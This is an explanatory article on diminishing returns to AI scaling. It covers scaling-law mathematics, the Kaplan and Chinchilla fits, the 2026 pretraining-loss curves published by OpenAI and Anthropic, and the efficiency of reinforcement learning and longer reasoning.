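# Diminishing returns to scaling AI, and whether frontier progress pays off in business, science and war

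## What does "diminishing returns to scaling" mean?

Scaling means making AI models more capable by using more computation, more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It has been the main method behind large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-2 took roughly 4 × 10^21 arithmetic operations to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, according to the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by Forethought. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much computation as the model before.

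Returns to scaling diminish when each additional unit of input adds less output than the one before, even though output still rises. Few people who work on AI models dispute that this happens. The disagreement is about how steeply returns diminish and how much that matters to whoever is paying.

### What developers spend, and what they get for it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers measure data in tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word, and model size in parameters. These three inputs are related. A standard model needs about six operations per parameter for each token it trains on, so compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, calculates the electricity used as compute divided by the efficiency of the hardware and software, so ninety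 times the compute at twice the efficiency uses 45 times the energy. Researchers are the hardest input to put into a formula. They find methods that reach the same performance with less compute, which the field calls algorithmic progress. "Effective compute" is raw compute multiplied by that gain in efficiency.

Compute is used for pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. In pretraining, the first and best-understood stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. In RL, which follows, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Inference compute is used each time the finished model runs, including for any reasoning it does before it answers. Developers still invest heavily in both training stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* release page (2026), for example, credits that model to large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and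 alignment. The mathematics below describes pretraining. Lu notes that researchers have not yet agreed on an equivalent formula for RL or inference.

People who talk about diminishing returns usually conflate two relationships. The first is between input and capability, or how much better a model gets when its developer spends ten times as much. The second is between capability and value, or how much more the better model is worth to a firm, a laboratory or an army. The two can behave quite differently. In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", which means steep diminishing returns. But he writes that the value of a steady rise in intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". Altman can point to the scaling laws as evidence for the first claim, but the essay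 offers no comparable evidence for the second, and most of the money depends on the second.

Scaling laws link inputs to capability only indirectly. They predict *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. Loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens that actually come next, so lower is better. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. Loss doesn't directly measure whether a model can fix a program or draft a contract. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that loss can fall along a smooth curve while performance on particular tasks improves, stalls or gets worse.

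### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's loss falls as its inputs grow. For training compute the usual form is

L(C) = L_min + A·C^(−a)

where L(C) is the loss after training with compute C, and L_min is the floor, the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The floor exists because language is partly unpredictable: nobody, however clever, can be certain of the next word. A is a constant that sets the scale of the curve. The exponent a controls how fast returns diminish, and a smaller a means a harder climb. The part above the floor, A·C^(−a), is the *reducible* loss.

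Most of the numbers in this debate come from two papers. In the first, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text, then measured the loss on text held back from training. Loss fell as a smooth power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other inputs were not limiting it.

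In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind studied how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more data. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's results had implied a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann's imply about 3.2 times as much of each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and more than four times the training tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

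Their fitted formula keeps size and data apart:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + P/N^0.34 + Q/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, P and Q are fitted constants, and 1.69 is the floor. If the developer splits the budget optimally, the two exponents combine into one for compute, a = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154.

With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or about 0.70, a cut of 30%. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give the general rule for halving it: the developer must multiply compute by 2^(1/a). For a = 0.154 that is about 90. Starting from one unit of compute and a reducible loss set at 100, the curve runs like this:

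| Total compute | Extra compute for this step | Reducible loss left | Loss removed by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100 | – |
| 10 | 9 | 70.1 | 29.9 |
| 100 | 90 | 49.2 | 20.9 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 34.5 | 14.7 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 24.2 | 10.3 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% less error than the one before. After a tenfold increase, one more unit of compute removes about a fourteenth as much error as it would have before.

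The figure of 90 depends heavily on the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which combine to about 0.178. With these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute. Changing the combined exponent by about two hundredths nearly halves the compute needed, so anyone quoting a figure for the next halving of the loss should say which fit it comes from.

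### Why another exponent gives a million

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a simpler curve with no floor, in which total loss is proportional to C^(−0.05). They knew that a floor above zero must exist, but they did not know where it was and saw no sign that their models were approaching it. On their curve, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute.

The two numbers differ so much because the factor of 90 is for halving only the loss above the floor, while Kaplan's figure is for halving the total loss. Suppose the total loss is 2.5 and the floor is 1.69, so that only 0.81, about a third of the total, can be removed. Ten times the compute removes 30% of that third and lowers the total to 2.26, a fall of about 10%. Kaplan's curve predicts 11% for the same step. The slope measured on total loss is a × (L − L_min)/L, which here is 0.154 × 0.32, or 0.05. The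 loss levels in the two papers are not strictly comparable, since they depend on the text and on how the developers split it into tokens, but the arithmetic shows how a floor can make the exponent measured on total loss small.

Pearce and Song (2024) checked this more carefully in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They used the Hoffmann curve to generate artificial training results at the small model sizes Kaplan had used, and counted compute as Kaplan did, leaving out the layers that turn tokens into numbers. They then fitted a curve with no floor and got an exponent between 0.066 and 0.069, near the 0.057 they take as Kaplan's figure. They recommend that future studies include a floor.

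The difference matters more for large models. Hoffmann's fitted constants put Chinchilla's own loss at about 1.92, only 0.23 above the floor. Ten times the compute would lower that loss by roughly 3.5%, while Kaplan's curve predicts an 11% reduction. So Kaplan's curve, despite producing the alarming million figure, predicts more room for improvement in large models. On Hoffmann's curve, no amount of compute can halve a total loss of 1.92, because 0.96 is below the floor.

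### Straight lines on logarithmic charts

Published scaling charts rarely look like bad news, and the reason is the axes. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal multiples: the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 1,000 to 10,000. Taking logarithms of the scaling law gives

log(L − L_min) = log A − a·log C

which is a straight line with slope −a. The table above, plotted this way, descends steadily to the right with no hint of a bend. On an ordinary horizontal axis running to 10,000, the first tenfold step takes up less than a thousandth of the width and the last one takes up nine-tenths. The curve drops almost vertically at the left edge, then creeps towards the floor.

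Ord's example is a pair of charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, an early reasoning model. They show accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rising in a straight line as compute grows. Only the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. In Kaplan's charts both axes are logarithmic, but the compute axis covers many powers of ten and the loss axis only about half a power of ten. Both are stretched to fill the frame, so the slope on the page is meaningless and a reader has to look at the numbers on the axes.

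Ord also observes that Hoffmann's loss curve bends even on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and concludes that its returns are worse than a power law's. That is right for total loss. But a floor on the loss produces this kind of bend even when the reducible part, the loss above the floor, keeps shrinking by the same percentage with each tenfold increase in scale. Zhao and Ren apply the straight line only to the reducible part, and only in the middle of the range, after an early stretch in which the model has learned almost nothing and before the floor dominates.

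### Ord's paradox and Gwern's answer

Ord's "scaling paradox" is that the same record of AI progress looks both shockingly impressive and shockingly unimpressive. People who used GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 noticed large leaps. Yet in most fields, Ord argues, a perceptible improvement is the least one would expect for 70 times the resources. Under Kaplan's exponent, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy (defined as one divided by the loss), and computer scientists would rarely call a problem with such compute requirements tractable. Ord resolves the paradox by arguing that progress has been impressive per year but poor per unit of resources, and treats the scaling laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

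The 20th-power figure comes from a fit that leaves out irreducible loss, the part that more compute cannot remove. With Hoffmann's exponent, the compute required grows as about the 6.5th power of the factor by which reducible loss is cut. That is still a terrible rate by ordinary engineering standards, so the paradox remains. But if the GPT models had followed Hoffmann's curve, a generation's 70-fold increase in compute would have removed nearly half the reducible loss, which makes it less surprising that users noticed the improvement.

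Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had answered the same complaint two months before Ord's essay, in the comments on *The importance of diminishing returns*, an Econlib post by the economist Scott Sumner. Sumner had drawn an analogy with someone who has fully absorbed ten well-chosen economics books and would not know even twice as much after reading a hundred. He also cited a Bloomberg report from November 2024 that Orion, a new OpenAI model, had fallen short of the company's hopes. Gwern replied that this was not news to anyone in the field: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Developers had measured the decline in detail and used the power laws to plan their models, so the news would be a model that did worse than the known curve predicts.

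Gwern then listed possible explanations for a disappointing model, and the list is useful for judging any headline about scaling. The training run may have gone wrong, or it may have gone properly and produced a model that still predicted text less well than the scaling curve forecast. The developer may have used only ten times GPT-4's compute rather than a hundred times, in which case modest gains are consistent with the curve. The model might also predict text as well as expected without doing better on harder tests, or do better on the tests without impressing users. Only a properly trained model that predicts text worse than expected is evidence against the scaling law for loss. Stalled test scores point to a gap between loss and capability, and unimpressed users point to a gap between capability and value.

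Ord and Gwern mostly don't contradict each other. Ord asks whether the gains predicted by the known scaling curve are worth the money, and Gwern asks whether models still follow that curve. Whether a model performs as well as the curve predicts doesn't settle whether it is worth the money.

### Diminishing returns, plateaus and shortages

A plateau means that further input adds almost nothing, which is a stronger claim than diminishing returns. In the formula, this happens when the loss comes close to L_min. Scores on a single test can also plateau while the model keeps improving, because a score cannot exceed 100%, whereas the length of task a model can finish has no such limit. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in the range they tested, though they noted that the loss had to flatten before it reached zero. Only measurements of later, much larger models can show whether those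 models have kept to the curve.

In a shortage, the curve still slopes downwards, but the developer cannot get the text, chips or electricity needed for the next step. From outside, a shortage of one input can look like a plateau. By Hoffmann's formula, Chinchilla's limited size accounts for about 0.09 of its roughly 0.23 of reducible loss, and its limited data for about 0.14. A developer who kept enlarging the model on the same 1.4 trillion tokens could therefore remove at most 0.09, and each enlargement would remove less than the last. An observer could conclude that scaling had stopped working, even though more data would reduce the loss further.

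Developers also leave a scaling curve by choice. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies moved compute from ever-larger pretraining runs to reasoning training for models they had already pretrained, because it offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining wasn't dead, "it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". In other words, reasoning training was still in its cheap early phase, and once its returns had fallen to the familiar rate, spending on pretraining would make sense again. Such a pause is weak evidence that returns to either method have flattened, because it makes sense to fund whichever one currently offers more improvement for the money.

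### Why a small gain can be worth a large bill

A small fall in loss can make a large difference to a long piece of work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified task of T tokens, all of which the model must get right. The chance of success is e^(−LT), where L is the reducible loss per token. If L is 0.001, the model succeeds at a 100-token task about 90% of the time, and halving L raises that to 95%, which a user might not notice. On a 1,000-token task, the same halving raises success from 37% to 61%. Real mistakes are not independent in this way, and a model can often go back and fix one, so the numbers are only illustrative. Still, the example shows why a developer might use 90 times the compute for an improvement that looks tiny on a loss chart.

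Ord gives another reason for the spending. When the scaling laws appeared, training runs were so cheap that a large company could still afford them at thousands of times the cost, and the possible reward was a share of all human labour. A developer also pays for training once and can then sell the model to millions of customers.

How far this reasoning applies depends on how fast value grows with capability. Suppose, as in Altman's rule, that every tenfold increase in spending buys an equal step of capability. Value per dollar then holds steady only if each step multiplies value by ten. If value grows faster, returns to spending increase, which Ord points out would explain a market with a few companies each investing as much as it can. If value grows more slowly, scaling can still be profitable for a while. For example, suppose a model costs $1 billion and earns $10 billion, and each step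 multiplies earnings by 2.5. The next model costs $10 billion and earns $25 billion, a much worse ratio, but it brings in an extra $15 billion for an extra $9 billion of cost. The one after costs $100 billion and earns $62.5 billion, so it loses money even though the scaling curve has not changed.

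## Is pretraining on more compute still making models better?

In late 2024, news stories began to report that scaling was dead. OpenAI's Orion had fallen short of the company's hopes, and other developers were reportedly also getting too little from larger pretraining runs to justify the cost. Outsiders had no way to check, because developers rarely publish how well their models predict text.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses in November and December 2026. OpenAI's loss barely moved between early 2023 and late 2025, with one exception, and then fell quickly in 2026. So pretraining is still making models better, but it is harder to say how much of the recent gain came from more compute and how much from better methods.

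### GPT-4.5 and the turn to reinforcement learning

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at the research group Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Elon Musk's company xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than smaller rivals. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier GPT had used far more than its predecessor.

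Transformer's explanation is mostly about chips and prices. If GPT-5 had followed the old trend, training it would have taken about 10^27 operations. You estimated that a run of that size takes at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. Improving an existing model with reinforcement learning was much cheaper.

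This explanation would be a convenient one for a company whose scaling had stopped working, so it is worth checking against GPT-4.5's loss. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, made the comparison in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, set loss beside a capability index, a single score that combines many tests. The Japanese news site oaoage lists the figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

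| Model | Reasons at length before answering? | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, which had more pretraining than GPT-4o, predicted text better and scored 10 points higher. Epoch AI, which created the index that Kaplan's resembles, found that models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year, so GPT-4.5's gain equaled more than a year and a half of progress at that rate. But reinforcement learning produced larger gains for less money. o1, released two months before GPT-4.5, scored 15 points above GPT-4o without predicting text any better, and o3 later scored 22 points above GPT-4o.

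OpenAI was already judging GPT-4.5 this way at the time. According to a summary by Weights & Biases, which sells machine-learning tools, the GPT-4.5 team had stopped trusting public benchmarks because copies of the questions end up in the training data. The team relied instead on loss measured on OpenAI's internal code, which it kept out of training. This makes it less likely that OpenAI picked the measure in 2026 because it made recent models look good.

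Reinforcement learning then accounted for most of the progress for about a year. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, Epoch AI's index rose at a rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI also found that GPT-5 improved dramatically over GPT-4 on the leading benchmarks of the day, as GPT-4 had over GPT-3. GPT-5 did so without the kind of large increase in pretraining that had produced GPT-4's gains.

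### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining losses of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers use such figures as a basis for shared safety limits. OpenAI measures the loss, which he calls log-perplexity, on a fixed sample of its own code that its models have not trained on. It tests the base model, before any reinforcement learning. Letting a model reason before it answers does not lower the figure.

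GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI has since trained models below 0.8, and Pachocki writes that one with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects "further transformative capabilities" between roughly 0.70 and 0.68. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance, GPT-4 40%, and the model at 0.76 47%. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. On that view, the model at 0.76 could pack OpenAI's code into about a sixth less space than GPT-4.

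Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, went through the chart model by model in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, has nearly the same loss, with GPT-4.5 the exception in that stretch. Loss starts to fall again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2's loss is far below GPT-5.2's. An unreleased OpenAI model has an even lower loss.

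METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the change in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss falls by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At those rates, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months from February to November 2026, compared with about 0.07 in the previous three years and more.

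The factor of seven depends heavily on how one fits the trend, though. A straight line fits the earlier period badly, because loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, more than the line gives for the whole period. Loss fell, stayed nearly flat for almost three years, and fell again. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, as the Swedish technology site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

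### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan answered Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the levels can't be compared, but the slopes can. According to METR's reading of the two curves, reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

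That difference is evidence against a general "scaling wall". If more pretraining had stopped improving models across the industry in 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's loss should have flattened too. The flat stretch looks more specific to OpenAI, which would fit the account that it had put its chips elsewhere. However, two companies are a small sample, and neither has published the compute behind its curve.

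### Why did loss fall faster in 2026?

OpenAI may simply have used far more compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, machine-learning researcher and author Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's chart as confirmation of what he had been arguing for a year. He would still like to see the same plot with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis.

The scaling law gives a rough idea of how much that omission matters. Suppose that Hoffmann's exponent of 0.154, fitted on web text, also holds for OpenAI's code. The compute needed to go from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 then depends on where the floor lies:

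| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, from and to | Effective compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 to 0.76 | about 3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.41 to 0.26 | about 19 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.16 | about 74 times |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for loss on its code, though it should be below 0.68 if Pachocki is right that models will get there. Without knowing the floor, we can't tell whether the fall in loss reflects a modest increase in effective compute or an enormous one. Effective compute also includes better methods, so even with a firm estimate of it, we would not know how many more chips OpenAI used. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus and speaking personally, who thinks that gains in compute efficiency, more than growth in compute itself, are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

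A second explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The pseudonymous LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and complains that METR left it out of its analysis. On gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements, which left it plenty of room to scale. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outside estimates are that the largest training runs take three to four months, and gw counts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for one or more such runs.

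Two features of the data favour gw. GPT-5.5's loss is close to GPT-4.5's, so the early part of the 2026 fall only brought OpenAI back to where it had been in February 2025. And Anthropic, which had no flat stretch to make up for, accelerated less. If gw is right, the sensible rate to project forward is the average over the whole period, including the flat years. That average is about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in early 2023 to the model at 0.76 in late 2026, roughly a quarter of METR's fast rate. If METR's fast segment reflects a lasting change, loss should keep falling at about 0.156 a year through 2027. Pachocki thinks a similar "avalanche" of pretraining advances is conceivable as early as 2027.

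A lasting change could come from AI systems speeding up AI research. Outsiders cannot check whether this is happening at Anthropic, the company METR has examined most closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

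Some of the fall may also come from how it is measured. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised two doubts. The first is that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes OpenAI's admission that its held-out sample is small. Ord's second doubt is that developers now train their models on a larger share of code, and a model that has seen more code will predict code better even if it has improved at nothing else.

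Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on the second doubt. Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlate strongly, and his main results barely change when he swaps one for another. This makes Ord's objection less worrying, but Ivanov could not run the test on OpenAI's models, and a heavy shift towards code at one company could still distort that company's curve.

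Mowshowitz mentions another possible distortion. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for it. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950. A model that predicts the file as well as before will have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. If OpenAI did not correct for this, it may have made some real progress in the years when its loss looks flat.

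### The Mythos jump

The most striking jump of 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced on 7 April, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and decided not to release publicly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, examines Anthropic's figures. On the company's version of the capability index, which includes internal tests, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, as read by eye from the chart. A gain of 8 points had previously taken about six months.

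Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up depends on where the new trend begins. If it begins at Opus 4.5, the yearly gain rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points, a factor of 1.86. If it begins one model later, at Opus 4.6, the gain rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points, a factor of 4.28. The larger estimate is based on little more than the gap between two models, and the blog's author thinks Mythos Preview is probably an outlier.

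Later models make it less likely that the jump at Mythos was purely a one-off. The LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits the points quite well.

Anthropic called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", but admitted that it could not support this publicly without revealing the research. A larger pretraining run may have contributed. Leaked material described Mythos as part of a new tier of models larger than Opus. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has speculated that Anthropic used around 10^27 operations, but the blog's author points out that Epoch AI's long-run trend in training compute would predict about that much.

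Claude Opus 4.7 is a useful comparison because Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview, so the two presumably drew on much of the same research. By Anthropic's measure, Opus 4.7 landed about 1 point above the old trend line and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. If the leak about size is accurate, we would expect this gap if bigger base models still help. Mythos could also have benefited from a method that Anthropic did not apply to Opus 4.7.

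On a rival reading, pretraining contributed little to any of Anthropic's acceleration. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes on LessWrong, the pseudonymous author points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability scores each sped up once, about twofold. OpenAI's did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic's speed-up is the same reinforcement-learning gain, a year later. That plausibly explains the change in slope, but it explains the Mythos jump less well, since Opus 4.7 should also have benefited from better reinforcement learning.

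### Lower loss without a matching jump in capability

Three METR researchers observed that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a break in trend at the time in 2026 when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, according to Techkoll's summary of their research note. If loss is a good guide to capability, the acceleration should have shown up in these broad indices of test results.

A METR note suggests that models can improve either when the base model gets better at predicting the next token or when a model learns to make better use of many tokens, by reasoning step by step, checking its work and trying again. The indices let models use as many tokens as they like, so they reflect both kinds of improvement, while loss measures only prediction. OpenAI's models may have gained mostly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025, and more from better prediction in 2026. The note offers this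 as a possible explanation, and METR says such notes are less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

If pretraining began to contribute much more in 2026 while scores on the index kept rising at the same pace, then either reinforcement learning began to contribute less or each further cut in loss now adds fewer points. The published data are not enough to tell which.

Ivanov's study of open-weight models gives the best available estimate of how much progress comes with better base models and how much happens without them. He predicted the scores of 19 reasoning models on Epoch AI's index from each model's release date and its base model's loss. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Loss and release date together explain about 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal loss, scores rise by 6.9 points with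 each later year of release, while the best open-weight models' scores rise by 13.3 points a year. So about 52% of the progress happens with no improvement in loss (confidence interval 35% to 75%), and the rest comes with better base models.

Ivanov warns that the result may not hold for the leading closed models. It is also a correlation, and release date reflects everything that changes over time, including reinforcement learning, data and how much a model reasons before it answers. Still, the result is evidence against both the view that pretraining no longer matters and the view that only pretraining matters.

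### Hooker's case against scaling

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who formerly led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance is weak and getting weaker. Small models now regularly beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Scaling laws also predict a model's loss, not how useful it will be.

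The evidence supports her on small models. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outscored Falcon 180B, a model more than 20 times its size and seven months older. The difference in training compute was smaller than the difference in size, because Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. By the usual formula, the small model used about a fifth as much compute as the large one. That is still an impressive reduction, but part of the small model's success comes from following Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to train smaller models on more data.

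A new small model beating an old large one also shows only that methods improve. Testing whether scale still helps requires comparing a small and a large model built with the same methods. Among the 2026 models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview are the closest to such a pair, and the reportedly larger one did better. Developers have also resumed heavy spending on pretraining now that they have more chips, which they would be unlikely to do if small models with clever training were always as good. This spending is weaker evidence than the test scores because competition can push companies into bad investments.

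Hooker's point about loss and usefulness holds up well. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Kaplan argues that loss misses most of what reinforcement learning adds, and that a developer can shift the loss by changing the training mix or the format of the test. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could otherwise be arbitrarily capable. Even people who accept that lower loss makes models more capable cannot say in advance which abilities will appear at which level. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis".

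Loss is an imperfect measure, but it can still be very informative. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data, keeping the type of data, the tokenizer and the architecture the same. Models that reached the same loss performed the same on a range of tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, they did better than guessing only once their loss fell below a certain threshold. Pachocki's remark about mathematics at around 0.76 describes the same pattern on a much larger scale, but it covers only one company's models, which also had reinforcement learning.

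OpenAI's 2026 loss curve contradicts Hooker's "slow death" thesis if "slow death" means that pretraining has stopped yielding improvements. The curve doesn't contradict another reading, that compute is becoming a poor predictor of model quality, because better methods could have produced the steep fall in loss.

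## How well do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning scale?

Besides pretraining, developers of the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 used compute for a reinforcement learning stage, and the finished models used more compute on each answer.

In a typical RL run, the model writes 16 attempts at the same problem and a program checks each answer. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to write out a correct solution, so a model can find methods its human-written training data doesn't contain. Extra inference compute lets the model write more reasoning before it answers, work longer with tools, or make several attempts in parallel, without changing its parameters.

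In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the gains due to RL from those due to longer reasoning. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he assumes was its starting point. The newer model's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. Ord used this trend to estimate its accuracy if it wrote only as many tokens as the older model. He credits the improvement at that length to RL and the rest to longer reasoning.

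| Test | Points gained from RL at equal length | Points gained from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

RL contributed more than the shares suggest. On MATH, it taught the newer model to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens as the older model, which presumably could not have used them well. But the developer pays for RL once, while the extra tokens add to the cost of every answer.

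### Why RL learns less from each operation

Pretraining gives the model feedback on every token, while RL on a task with a checkable answer gives feedback only once, at the end of a long attempt. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the site of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord measures this difference in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

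Specifying one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model late in pretraining can predict much of the next token, so Ord estimates that seeing it supplies only about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail verdict supplies at most 1 bit on average, when the model succeeds half the time, and about 0.47 bits when it succeeds 90% of the time.

DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem. So RL on such problems provides less than 0.0001 bits of information per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens, which would make the ratio about 3 million.

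Ord calls these figures upper limits on what a model could learn, so the model may learn less from either method. Partial credit could supply more than 1 bit per attempt. The bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, while the wording of a hasty internet comment usually isn't.

His 3 bits probably also overstate the information gained from pretraining, because they include the irreducible part of the loss. Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.23 is only about a third of a bit per token. Counting only that part shrinks the gap about tenfold, but it is still a factor of thousands.

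RL also gets less work out of each chip because it spends most of its time generating text, which uses chips less fully than pretraining does. In estimating training costs, Epoch AI assumes that RL runs at 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed and pretraining at 15% to 35%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of operations takes twice as long in RL.

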